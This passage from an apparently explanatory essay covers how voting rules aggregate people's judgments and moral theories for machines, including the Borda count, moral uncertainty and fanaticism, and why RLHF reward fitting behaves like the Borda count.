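The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that voters change their rankings independently. If 55% of voters prefer *a* to *b*, and a news story about a crash persuades a tenth of them to switch to *b* while nobody switches the other way, support for *a* falls to 49.5%, regardless of the number of voters.

Weaker connections between voters are enough to cause trouble. If the answers of any two voters have a correlation of *ρ* around their usual values, the variance of *a*'s share among *n* voters is

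0.15 × 0.85 × (1/*n* + *ρ*(1 − 1/*n*)).

As *n* grows, the first term in the brackets approaches zero and the second approaches *ρ*. With a correlation of only 0.05, the standard deviation of *a*'s share never falls below about eight percentage points. The average share for *a* is 53.5%, so if the shared shifts roughly follow a normal distribution, the majority reverses about a third of the time, even with 1,000 voters.

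The repeated surveys provide little evidence about how large such shared shifts are. They lasted about two weeks and kept the wording of the repeated comparisons the same. Boerstler and colleagues also state that they did not examine whether participants' combined judgment was stable.

Elections offer some indirect evidence. Labour's lead of four seats in February 1974 had become a lead of 42 by October of the same year. Boehmer and colleagues take this as a sign that many voters can change their minds soon after an election. Independent changes by millions of people would largely have cancelled out, so much of the movement must have gone in one direction. (Small shifts in votes can produce large shifts in seats, however, and the people who voted in October were not exactly the same ones.)

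### Keeping the machine's model up to date

Boerstler and colleagues recommend repeating the same questions at different times for difficult, high-stakes decisions. A single survey may be enough for clear cases. A designer could therefore repeat mainly the comparisons in which the group is closely divided, because individual changes can alter those results.

Asking the same people again also helps to tell a shared shift from random noise. If their underlying views stay the same, switches from *a* to *b* should be about as common as switches from *b* to *a*. Suppose 30 people change their answers between two surveys, 22 towards *b* and eight towards *a*. If both kinds of switch were equally likely, an imbalance at least that large, in either direction, would occur less than 2% of the time, so the designer has good reason to think that opinion has moved.

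Another method is to give old answers less weight. Keswani and colleagues mention 2024 work by Son and others that gives more weight to people's latest choices when training a model. In a simple version, each answer counts for a fixed fraction of the one after it. Suppose a stakeholder chooses *a* in three surveys and then *b* in two. With equal weights, *a* leads 3 to 2. If each answer counts half as much as the next, *b* leads 1.5 to about 0.44.

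That result is right if she has changed her mind, but wrong if she made two careless choices. With a fraction of one half, the latest answer always outweighs all the earlier ones combined, so a single careless answer determines how the model represents her. With a fraction of 0.9, the model filters out more noise but responds more slowly to a real change.

The machine could also keep its current choice until another option is clearly ahead. With 100 voters and the 15% rate, an evenly divided group would give a particular option 57 or more answers only about 3% of the time. A charity might therefore change a standing policy only when the alternative reaches 57. This prevents the policy from switching back and forth, but it favours whichever option came first, so it is not neutral. That may be acceptable for a delivery policy that people plan around, but it is harder to defend for a car, where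 the existing choice may reflect only noise in the first survey.

None of these methods shows which changes the machine should follow. When participants used fewer features in later sessions, they may have been tired or may have worked out what mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues point out that the designer should ignore the change in the first case and adopt it in the second, although the recorded choices may be the same. They therefore suggest collecting people's reasons as well as their choices. The food charity's researchers could do this with about two dozen people whom they met in person, but a designer with more than a million voters could ask only a sample.

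## Can the same rules aggregate moral theories instead of people?

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) that a person who is unsure which moral theory is right can treat the theories as voters and weight each theory's ranking of the options by her credence in that theory.

Suppose the designer of a food charity's software has to choose between recipients *a*, *b* and *c*. She has a credence of 0.40 in utilitarianism, which ranks them *a > b > c* because *a* would feed the most people. She has 0.35 in prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the worst off and ranks the recipients *b > c > a*. The remaining 0.25 is in a theory that puts promises first, which ranks them *c > a > b* because the charity has promised this delivery to *c*.

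Many philosophers think doubt about which moral theory is true has no bearing on what a person ought to do. In the online interview *Will MacAskill on Normative Uncertainty*, MacAskill says that perhaps most philosophers hold this view, which he calls silly. Whoever is right, the designer has to program something, and she can't tell the software to follow the true theory if she doesn't know which one it is.

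The Borda count is vulnerable to tactical voting, but this doesn't matter to someone weighing moral theories in her own mind, because theories can't misreport their rankings. It does matter if she takes her credences from a survey, because respondents can exaggerate their support for a theory.

### Why not follow the most credible theory?

The simplest method, called My Favourite Theory, is to follow whichever theory has the highest credence. MacAskill and colleagues reject it with the example of a judge who is confident that a defendant is innocent. She can convict him, order a retrial or acquit him, but if she acquits him, a crowd outside will riot and people will die.

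| Theory | Credence | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.35 | convict > retrial > acquit |
| Common-sense morality | 0.34 | retrial > acquit > convict |
| Deontology | 0.31 | acquit > retrial > convict |

If she follows her favourite theory, she convicts, although she is 65% confident that this is the worst option. Plurality, which here means choosing the option most likely to be best, gives the same result. The Borda count gives the retrial 1.34 points, the acquittal 0.96 and the conviction 0.70. The retrial is also the Condorcet winner, so this case counts against following one theory but doesn't favour the Borda count over majority rules.

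MacAskill and colleagues prefer to maximise expected choiceworthiness when they can. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it, according to a given moral theory. For each option, the decision-maker multiplies its choiceworthiness under each theory by her credence in that theory and adds up the results. She then picks the option with the highest total.

This requires every theory to specify how much better one option is than another, and some don't. On MacAskill and colleagues' reading, Kant considers murder worse than lying and lying worse than failing to help someone, but under his theory it makes no sense to ask which gap is larger. The theories also need a common scale. A rights-based theory forbids killing one person to save fifty, while utilitarianism requires it, and there is no obvious way to tell under which theory the stakes are higher. If the theories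 only rank the options, MacAskill and colleagues recommend the Borda count.

### The case for the Borda count

Their main argument uses Updating Consistency, the requirement that a person's decision not become worse by a theory's standards when she becomes more confident in that theory. This is the counterpart of the participation axiom, with added credence in place of added voters.

Majority-based rules can violate it. In one of their examples, a military commander has to take aid through enemy territory and divides her credence between five theories. One theory, which she gives a credence of 1/16, forbids killing enemy civilians or engineers as a means to an end. Minimax first selects equipping her soldiers with much heavier weapons. When new arguments raise her credence in that theory to 1/4, minimax selects bombing an ammunition factory and killing ten engineers, which the theory ranks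 lower. Under the Borda count, the same change in credence switches the selected option from bombing a hospital, which the theory ranks last, to the heavier weapons, which it ranks second.

The argument is weaker for choices between three options, where minimax with a fixed tie-breaking order avoids the no-show paradox.

Other positional scoring rules also satisfy Updating Consistency, so MacAskill and colleagues add the cancellation axiom to single out the Borda count. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.5 in a theory that ranks *a > b > c* and 0.5 in one that ranks *c > b > a*. Every pair of options ties, so all three are equally good under the axiom. But a cautious person might prefer *b*, since neither theory ranks it last. MacAskill and colleagues reply that someone who is risk-neutral when maximising expected choiceworthiness should be risk-neutral here too.

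That answer assumes that *b* lies halfway between *a* and *c*, but theories that only rank options don't specify the distances between them. The philosopher Christian Tarsney objects more generally that the Borda count, by giving equal points for each step in a ranking, seems to treat theories as if they specified those distances.

### A cycle between theories

In the food charity example, the designer is 65% confident that *a* is better than *b*, 75% confident that *b* is better than *c* and 60% confident that *c* is better than *a*. These majorities form a cycle. The Borda scores are:

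- *a*: 0.40 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.05
- *b*: 0.40 × 1 + 0.35 × 2 = 1.10
- *c*: 0.35 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.85

The Borda count therefore picks *b*. The favourite theory, minimax and Kemeny's rule all pick *a*.

MacAskill and colleagues discuss a similar cycle, in which a manager choosing between three job applicants has credences of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 in three rankings. The rankings are rotations of one another, so each applicant appears once in every place. MacAskill and colleagues conclude that the ranking with the highest credence should prevail, and they treat the Borda count's agreement as a point in its favour. The same reasoning would pick *a* for the food charity, but the Borda count does not, because in a cycle like this one *b* overtakes *a* whenever the credence in *b > c > a* is more than one third. Their intuition therefore counts against the Borda count here.

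### Adding a near-copy

Now suppose the software adds the option of delivering to *a*, but half an hour later, and every theory ranks this just below the original delivery to *a*. Option *a* gains a point from every theory because they all rank it above the new option. Option *b* gains a point only from prioritarianism, and *c* gains one from prioritarianism and one from the promise-based theory.

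| Option | Score before | Points gained | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1.05 | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| *b* | 1.10 | 0.35 | 1.45 |
| *c* | 0.85 | 0.60 | 1.45 |
| *a*, half an hour later | – | – | 1.05 |

Option *a* now wins easily, although nobody has learned anything about morality or about the recipients.

MacAskill and colleagues respond by giving each option a size, so that the sizes add up to 1. An option's score from a theory is the total size of the options ranked below it minus the total size of those ranked above it. If *a*, *b* and *c* each have a size of one third, *b* wins with 0.067, ahead of *a* with 0.033 and *c* with −0.100. When the software splits an option into two versions, the versions share its size.

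This works for the case they use to illustrate it, where a person can divert a runaway train by pushing a switch left or right. The two versions are morally equal, so splitting the option leaves its score unchanged. But the later delivery is slightly worse than the earlier one. If each version gets half of *a*'s third, the original delivery scores 0.20 and still beats *b*, which stays at 0.067. A worse copy raises the original's score by the copy's size, so *b* keeps its lead only if the copy gets less than a tenth of *a*'s share.

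The designer also has to decide how large each option is. Tarsney doubts that any natural way of measuring size would keep irrelevant facts from affecting the result. In the food charity example, this could happen if *a* and *b* are open all afternoon but *c* closes early, and the designer measures an option by the number of possible delivery times. If *a* and *b* each have a size of 0.4 and *c* has 0.2, *a* wins by 0.08 to −0.02. The winner changes from *b* to *a* because *c* closes early, even though *c* loses either way.

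Tarsney would instead use a majority-based rule that rejects an option only if another option beats it and also beats every option it beats. This rule rejects the later delivery but keeps *a*, *b* and *c*. Adding this near-copy doesn't change the result because the rule doesn't make the hard choice among those three.

Nehring (2018), in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, also finds the Borda count implausibly sensitive to minor variants and to options that everyone ranks below another. He proposes weighting the comparisons between options according to the profile. A simpler precaution would be to delete any option that every theory ranks below the same alternative. This restores *b* in the example, but it fails if any theory, however small its credence, prefers the later delivery.

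### Many decisions in a row

Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that several methods, including the favourite theory and the Borda count, can recommend a series of choices that is worse, according to every theory, than the opposite series. This may matter more for a machine that repeats its procedure thousands of times than for a judge who faces a terrible dilemma once.

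Voting on each decision separately can lead to a result that is worse than never acting under every theory. Suppose three theories have equal credence and a machine must decide three times whether to act. Each time, acting is 1 point better than not acting under two theories and 3 points worse under the remaining one, which is a different theory each time. The Borda count recommends acting in all three cases, so the total under each theory is 1 + 1 − 3 = −1.

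The designer could avoid this by having the theories rank whole policies. Every theory would rank "never act" above "always act", so the Borda count could not choose "always act". She would need to know roughly which decisions the machine will face, and these are easier to predict for a food charity than for a car.

### Fanaticism

Now suppose the food charity's three theories do measure the options on a common scale. Utilitarianism and prioritarianism give their first, second and third choices 2, 1 and 0 points. Under the promise-based theory, breaking a promise is very serious, so *c* gets 10 points, *a* 1 and *b* 0. The expected choiceworthiness of *c* is then 0.35 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.85, against 1.10 for *b* and 1.05 for *a*. Option *c* wins even though the only theory that ranks it first has the lowest credence.

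With large enough numbers, a theory with a credence of one in a million could do the same. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. MacAskill and colleagues report a related example from Brian Hedden, in which a policy would raise the world's population from 6 to 24 billion but halve average happiness. The policy is better according to total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's happiness, but worse according to average utilitarianism. If a unit of total happiness counts as much as a unit of average happiness, a person who maximises expected choiceworthiness must support the policy unless she is more than 99.9999999916% sure of the average view.

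The Borda count prevents this by ignoring the size of the numbers. With three options, a theory with a credence of 0.25 can give one option a lead of at most 0.5 points over another. But the Borda count also ignores real differences in what is at stake. A theory on which two recipients are almost equally good has as much influence on their order as one on which the choice between them is a matter of life and death.

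MacAskill and colleagues recommend variance voting as a compromise for theories that assign the options numerical scores but share no common scale. It rescales the scores so that every theory's scores have the same variance, a measure of how far scores spread around their average, and then adds them up, weighted by credence. In the example, this gives *b* 1.10, *a* about 0.85 and *c* about 0.80. Even if the promise-based theory gave *c* a million points, *c* would get only about 0.78. They do not recommend variance voting when a common scale exists, so it is not a general solution to fanaticism.

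A designer may also have credence in both kinds of theory. One seemingly natural method is to combine the theories that measure options first, then hold a Borda count between the result and the theories that only rank. Under this method, losing confidence in a theory can improve the outcome by that theory's standards. Suppose she has a credence of 4/9 in a theory that only ranks the options *a > b > c*, 2/9 in one that scores them 20, 10 and 0, and 3/9 in one that scores them 0, 10 and 20. Combining the two scoring theories gives *c > b > a* with a weight of 5/9, so *c* wins. If she then drops the theory that scores *a* highest and rescales the other credences, *a* wins by 4/7 to 3/7.

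MacAskill and colleagues therefore tentatively suggest converting rankings into Borda scores, scaling these to have the same variance as the other theories' scores, and adding all the scores in one step. They credit Tarsney with showing that this method can still violate Updating Consistency when the facts are uncertain too.

### Tests with software

In *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues (2023) tried such votes on Moral Machine data. They used the answers of 51,122 people who had each judged all 13 dilemmas, and wrote six principles as simple instructions:

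- save the most lives, including animals;
- save the most human lives;
- save the most years of human life;
- sacrifice the passengers rather than involve pedestrians;
- do the same where possible, and otherwise do not swerve;
- save pedestrians who are crossing legally.

To count years of life, they assumed that children were 10, adults 35 and seniors 60, and that everyone would live to 85. Saving a child therefore counted for as much as saving three seniors.

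The researchers estimated each person's credence in a principle from the share of her choices that clearly fitted it. They averaged these estimates over the population and gave each principle a proportional number of delegates in an imaginary parliament of 100. The parliament then decided dilemmas by majority vote, by the Borda count or by letting the largest group of delegates decide. For each rule, the researchers counted how many of the six principles its decisions respected or violated.

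The Borda count seemed to do well on average, but Kuilman and colleagues declined to claim a significant advantage. The number of principles respected varied widely between dilemmas, and they thought the results depended too much on how they had written the principles. They had also left out virtue ethics because it was hard to turn into instructions.

The test also provides little evidence about the Borda count, because each dilemma has only two options. With two options, the rule differs from majority voting mainly in letting delegates abstain when their principle doesn't favour either side.

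Near-copies of a principle can also distort the result, just as near-copies of an option can. Suppose people's choices fit "save more lives" 60% of the time and "protect those who obey the law" 40% of the time, so the first principle gets 60 of the 100 delegates. If the designer instead enters it as three similar principles that each fit 60% of the choices, together they get 180/220 of the delegates, or about 82.

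*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2021), by Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman, applied voting between moral theories to software agents that learn by trial and error. One method gives each theory a voting budget that depends on its credence, and another uses variance voting. In simple simulated trolley problems, uncertainty between theories helped prevent some of the extreme behaviour that can result from committing to a single theory.

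### Credences that depend on the situation

The credences in these tests stay the same in every situation. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that credences should depend on how well a machine can apply each theory at the time. Their example is a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. It can save either scarce insulin or an unconscious patient. The insulin could save dozens of people if the blockade lasts, but the robot has little time or computing power to predict whether it will.

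Suppose the initial credences are 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a duty to rescue anyone in immediate danger. Because the utilitarian judgment of the left room is unreliable, Szabo and Modgil multiply utilitarianism's credence for that room by 0.1. After rescaling so that the two credences sum to 1, utilitarianism has a credence of about 0.13 for the left room and still 0.6 for the right room.

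Using different credences for different options can make the machine choose an option that ranks below another under every theory, which violates weak Pareto. Szabo and Modgil show this with two versions of utilitarianism. Under act utilitarianism, the robot calculates the consequences of each action. Under two-level utilitarianism, it follows established rules where they exist and calculates otherwise. The two-level theory has a rule in favour of saving the patient, so the robot's limits make judgments under that theory less reliable only for the left room.

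| | Score, left room | Credence, left room | Score, right room | Credence, right room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 0.40 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Weighted total | 2.20 | | 2.61 | |

Both theories favour the left room, but the robot goes to the right. Szabo and Modgil prove that this can happen with any aggregation method that responds to the theories' scores in a certain way, if the context can change the credences freely.

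They argue that this is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which one option does better within every group but worse on average, and not a defect. In their account of a well-known case at the University of California, Berkeley, women had a higher admission rate than men in each department but a lower rate overall, because more of them applied to departments that rejected most applicants. The robot's right room benefits in the same way, because most of its weight falls on the theory that gives both rooms high scores.

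The comparison with Berkeley explains the reversal but doesn't justify it. The usual lesson from Berkeley is that overall admission rates are misleading about whether departments treated women unfairly. If theories correspond to departments, the same reasoning would favour the left room, which both theories rank higher.

The reversal also depends on where a theory's scale starts. If two-level utilitarianism scored the rooms 1 and 0 instead of 4 and 3, the difference would be the same, but the left room would win 1 to 0. With a single set of credences, subtracting 3 from both of a theory's scores lowers both totals equally, so it can't change the winner. The proposal therefore requires theories to have a meaningful zero point, and many do not.

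The best defence is that the agreement between the theories may be weak evidence, because both favour the insulin on the basis of the same doubtful prediction about the blockade. But the robot could include that doubt in the scores. The insulin might save 30 people, but only if the blockade lasts. If the chance of that is 10%, a utilitarian expects the insulin to save three people, which is still more than one. If the chance is 2%, the expected number is 0.6, and act utilitarianism favours the patient. The theories might then disagree, and the robot could save the patient without overriding both. If both still favoured the insulin after this correction, it is hard to see what reason would remain for saving the patient instead.

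A designer can also let credences depend on the situation and still satisfy weak Pareto by using the same adjusted credences for every option in a decision. With credences of 0.13 and 0.87 for both rooms, the left room wins by 3.61 to 2.61.

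## Which voting rule does the training of language models apply?

The designers of the car and food systems chose a voting rule openly. Developers of language models also combine many people's judgments, including judgments about ethical questions, but they seldom name a rule. Their usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

1. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer.
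2. A reward model learns to give every answer a score, its reward, so that answers people choose tend to score higher than answers they reject.
3. Further training makes the language model more likely to give answers with high rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

The reward model normally uses the Bradley-Terry model from the kidney study. If two answers have rewards *r*(*x*) and *r*(*y*), it predicts that people choose *x* with probability 1/(1 + e^−(*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*))). Each answer has the same reward no matter who judges it. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that this assumes one true reward function, which people's choices reflect with some noise. When people really disagree, fitting the function combines their preferences in a way that nobody explicitly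 chose.

### Why rewards follow the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this method ranks answers by Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited data, all pairs compared equally often, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Under these conditions, ranking answers by average win rate gives the same order as ranking them by Borda points.

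In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof that answers with higher average win rates get higher rewards. With the best-fitting rewards, each answer's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate. If the prediction for an answer were too low, raising its reward would improve the fit. Since a higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, ranking answers by reward gives the same order as ranking them by actual win rate. The paper traces the underlying equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results.

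Suppose a user asks whether to tell a friend that her husband is having an affair. Answer *a* is to tell her, *b* is to urge the husband to tell her himself, and *c* is to stay out of it. Of the people who judge the answers, 60% rank them *a > b > c* and 40% rank them *b > c > a*.

| Answer | Wins against the others | Borda points per person | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 60% against *b*, 60% against *c* | 1.2 | 1.24 |
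| *b* | 40% against *a*, 100% against *c* | 1.4 | 1.55 |
| *c* | 40% against *a*, 0% against *b* | 0.4 | 0 |

The reward model predicts that 58% of people prefer *b* to *a*, but 60% actually prefer *a* to *b*. Training would therefore favour *b*, although most people think *a* is the best answer.

This isn't obviously a mistake, since nobody ranks *b* last and 40% of people rank *a* last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones. They also report the standard criticism that it can favour bland answers over distinctive ones.

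### How the data can change the winner

An answer's win rate depends on which other answers it is compared with. In the example, *b* leads because everyone prefers it to *c*. If developers draw the answers for each comparison at random and fewer than a fifth of them are *c*, then *a* gets the highest reward, even though no one's preferences have changed.

Near-copies have a similar effect. Halpern and colleagues note that language models often word the same answer in many ways, and that the number of wordings depends partly on how developers sampled and filtered the answers. They describe a remedy by Procaccia and others that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others. Like the option sizes that MacAskill and colleagues proposed for near-copies, this remedy requires the designer to decide how to measure similarity.

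Developers can also change the voting rule unintentionally, through a step that looks like cleaning up noisy data. According to Halpern and colleagues, many take a majority vote among the people who judged each pair and train the reward model only on the result. The rewards then follow Copeland's rule, so *a* wins in the example.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), often only one person judges a given pair of responses. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and others that RLHF then follows pairwise majorities and selects Condorcet winners. But the recorded majority for each pair is then just one person's answer, and most people may disagree with it.

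Because the standard method follows the Borda count, people can also gain by misreporting their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out.

### When the reward must be a simple function

The Borda result assumes that the reward model can score each answer independently. In practice it must also score answers that nobody has compared, so it calculates rewards from features of the text. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features, the same form as the voter models in the car system. They tested two properties:

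- *Pareto optimality*: the rewards respect every unanimous preference, as Arrow's theorem also requires.
- *Pairwise majority consistency*: if majorities put all the answers in a consistent order, and some weighted sum can produce that order, the fitted reward produces it too.

They proved that the standard method can violate both, even when it has everyone's complete rankings. The violation of Pareto optimality is more surprising, because the Borda count and all other standard voting rules for ranking options satisfy it.

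*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows how this can happen with a single voter. In an example like theirs, one person judges answers by detail and tact, with weights of 0.5 and 1. These features measure differences from a typical answer, so their values can be negative. The reward model must choose two weights whose squares add up to 1.

| Answer | Detail | Tact | Her score | Fitted reward |
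|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| *b* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *c* | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

She prefers *c* to *b*, but the fitted reward puts *b* above *c*. Two of the three comparisons involve *a*, which has much more detail than the others. Putting nearly all the weight on detail lets the model predict these two comparisons with more confidence. The fit gains more from this than it loses from the small error about *b* and *c*.

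Ordinary training need not limit the size of the weights like this, but disagreement between people has a similar effect because large weights produce confident predictions, which fit the data poorly when people's choices are divided.

A more flexible reward model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that Pareto optimality can still fail for polynomials of any fixed degree and for some small neural networks. Fitting a weighted sum does satisfy Pareto optimality, though not pairwise majority consistency, in an idealised dataset where the comparisons cover all directions of difference evenly and all differences are equally large. Hollender and Kraiczy therefore suggest keeping the usual training method and choosing the comparisons better.

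Ge and colleagues instead propose a new rule, *leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality*. It allows only rankings that a weighted sum can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. It puts first the answer with the highest Copeland score among those that can come first in such a ranking, then fills each later place in the same way. In the example with one voter, it returns her own ranking, *a > c > b*.

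This rule satisfies both properties using only the unanimous preferences and the answer each majority prefers. However, the guarantee assumes that each person's ranking comes from a weighted sum of the same features. The kidney interviews suggest that many people don't judge ethical choices that way.

Unanimity is also rare when many people judge the answers. Hollender and Kraiczy think the problem is more relevant when the voters are a few written principles, as in constitutional AI, a training method in which a model compares answers according to such principles. A violation of Pareto optimality could then give an answer a higher reward than another even though it is both less helpful and more toxic.

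### How much welfare a rule can lose

Even a rule that satisfies these properties may serve people badly, because comparisons don't directly measure how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college.

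Suppose 80% of users have high incomes. Leaving out the grants is worth 0.1 to each of them and nothing to the others. Including the grants is worth 1 to each low-income student and nothing to the others. Including them has the higher average value, 0.2 against 0.08, but 80% of users prefer to leave them out. If everyone chooses the option they prefer, the reward model learns to score leaving them out higher, and the average user gets 40% of the value she could have had.

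A rule's *distortion* is the largest possible ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the rule's choice. The version described earlier used distances between voters and options instead of utilities. If people always choose the answer they like better, the distortion of the Borda count and Copeland's rule has no upper limit, because the majority's benefit can be arbitrarily small.

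Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, avoid this by assuming that people choose with some randomness. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a person chooses *x* over *y* with probability

1/(1 + e^−β(*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*))).

The number β measures how closely choices follow utilities. (It is unrelated to the feature weights *β* in the car system.) At β = 3, a person chooses the best possible answer over the worst 95% of the time, but when the utilities of two answers differ by 0.1, the person chooses the better one only 57% of the time.

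This changes the result for the chatbot. High-income students have little at stake and choose almost at random, while low-income students nearly always choose the grants. At β = 3, about 53% of all choices favour including the grants, so the better answer wins. At β = 10, choices follow utilities more closely, and 58% favour leaving the grants out.

Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, proved that under this assumption the distortion of both the Borda count and Copeland's rule is at most

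β(1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β),

however many options there are. At β = 3 this is about 3.3, so the winner provides at least 30% of the best achievable average. For the Borda count, an earlier bound by Gölz and colleagues, the square of half this expression, is tighter when β is below about 3.8. It gives 2.7 at β = 3 but 25 at β = 10, where the new bound gives 10.

Gölz and colleagues also proved that if each person makes only one comparison and there are many options, no rule can guarantee a distortion below half the expression, or about 1.7 at β = 3. A maximal lottery achieves this limit. It picks an option at random, with probabilities set so that no option beats the lottery on average when each comparison is weighted by the size of its majority. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks it. In the earlier nine-voter cycle, where the Borda count picked *b*, the lottery picks *a*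 with probability 5/9, *b* with 3/9 and *c* with 1/9.

Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to training language models. It is designed to find a model whose answers people prefer to any rival model's at least half the time. The table compares it with RLHF and with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

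| Training method | Voting rule | Distortion for large β, no limit on drift | Distortion with a limit on drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | Borda count | about β | can grow exponentially with β |
| Nash learning | maximal lottery | about β/2 | about β/2 |

Limiting how far the model can drift makes RLHF much worse in some cases, because the model may be unable to learn the answer with the highest reward. Suppose β = 5. For 97% of people, answer *c* is worth 1, *a* is worth 0.2 and *b* is worth 0. For the other 3%, *b* is worth 1, and *a* and *c* are worth 0. On average, *a* is worth 0.19 and *b* is worth 0.03, and people choose *a* over *b* 71% of the time.

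Now suppose 99% of the answers in the comparison data are *c*. The rewards of *a* and *b* then depend almost entirely on how often each beats *c*. *a* does so 3.2% of the time and *b* 3.6%, so *b* gets a higher reward. This does little harm if the model learns to give *c*. But if the model almost never gave *c* before training and the limit keeps it that way, training moves it towards *b*, the worst of the three. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether the loss can be this large when the compared answers come from the model itself.

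All these bounds assume that everyone's choices follow the same formula with the same β, that people's utilities are comparable, and that the number of choices is very large. The kidney surveys give the formula some support, since people changed their answers more often when the two patients had similar scores. But as with the voters' weights in the car system, consistent answers don't necessarily mean strong preferences. A designer who puts rights first also may not accept average utility as the standard, because it is utilitarian.

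### Should developers choose the rule deliberately?

Conitzer and colleagues argue that social choice theory should guide who gives feedback, what form it takes and how developers combine it. They expect this to make systems fairer, more accurate on factual questions (because diverse groups overlook less) and more widely accepted. They note that the researchers who introduced constitutional AI called their own choice of principles "fairly ad-hoc".

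Their example with 23 voters shows how much the rule matters. Four voters rank the options *a > b > c*, four *a > c > b*, nine *b > c > a*, four *c > a > b* and two *c > b > a*. The Borda count picks *c*, instant-runoff voting picks *a*, and ranked pairs, which here ignores the narrowest majority in the cycle, picks *b*. Standard reward fitting would pick *c*, like the Borda count, whether or not the developers had considered the alternatives.

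Combining diverse feedback could make a model's behaviour inconsistent, for example when majorities form a cycle. Conitzer and colleagues argue that social choice theory studies these problems and offers ways to prevent them.

A stronger objection is that changing the rule may bring little practical benefit. Ge and colleagues emphasise that their results are theoretical and that they did not aim to outperform existing methods. Alipour and Goyal see their bounds as support for the Borda-like methods that developers already use.

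Another objection is that no voting rule can make a single reward represent people who want different things. Halpern and colleagues survey alternatives, such as separate reward models for groups or individual users, though models for individuals could reinforce what those users already believe. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes representing groups in proportion to their size, which conflicts with pairwise majority consistency except in a limiting case.

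These objections count more against particular replacement rules than against choosing a rule deliberately. Any method that fits one reward to people's conflicting choices already favours some people's preferences over others', so developers should at least know which rule they are using.

Two experiments suggest that the voting rule can matter in practice. Siththaranjan and colleagues used data from the AI company Anthropic in which people had judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They tested reward models on prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the helpfulness judgments scored the harmful answer higher 52% of the time, compared with 4% for a model trained only on harmlessness and 25% for one trained on both.

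They then trained a model that learned a range of possible scores for each answer, and ranked answers by the low end of that range, so an answer that did badly on either criterion ranked low. This reduced the rate to 13%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) penalised a reward model for contradicting unanimous or majority preferences. On a dataset of real people's judgments, it contradicted 16% fewer of these preferences than a model with standard training.

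Neither experiment measured moral judgments, so neither shows whether a model trained under another rule would give different advice about the affair. Developers could test this by training two copies of a model on the same moral comparisons, one on each person's choices and the other on only the majority's choice, and comparing their answers.

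## Can the machine give reasons for the chosen option?

Suppose a food charity's software sends a delivery to one pantry, and the director of another asks why. The charity could show her the vote count, which proves that the software followed its voting rule. It could defend the rule by citing its general properties, such as treating all voters equally. Or it could start from principles that she accepts and show, step by step, that no other recipient could win given how the voters ranked them.

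The machine can most easily explain its choice by showing the vote count. Peters, Procaccia and colleagues (2020) observe in *Explainable Voting* that this lets voters check the procedure but is unlikely to make them confident in the decision.

The charity can also explain the result by citing only part of the ballots. *Abductive and Contrastive Explanations* (2024) looks for the smallest part that guarantees the winner. In the eleven-voter profile, it takes nine ballots to guarantee that *b* wins under plurality: all five that rank *b* first, and two each that rank *a* and *c* first. If nine people had ranked *b* first, any six of their ballots would be enough. The paper finds that these explanations generally get longer as the margin of victory shrinks and voters agree less. *Explaining Tournament Solutions with Minimal Supports* (2025) applies a similar idea to rules that use pairwise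 majorities.

Defending the rule by its properties may not explain how those principles lead to the result. A designer could cite the theorem that only the Borda count satisfies neutrality, reinforcement, faithfulness and cancellation. But as Peters and colleagues point out, users would have to take the theorem on trust unless they were experts in linear algebra.

### Deriving a result from principles

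Cailloux and Endriss (2016), in *Arguing about Voting Rules*, showed how to derive Borda results directly from axioms. Boixel and Endriss (2020), in *Automated Justification of Collective Decisions via Constraint Solving*, extended the approach to any collection of axioms. In their definition, a justification consists of a normative basis, which is a set of axioms, and an explanation, which applies those axioms to particular rankings and options. It must meet four conditions:

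- *Explanatoriness*: every voting rule that obeys the listed applications selects the outcome, and leaving out any of them breaks this guarantee.
- *Relevance*: every application comes from an axiom in the basis.
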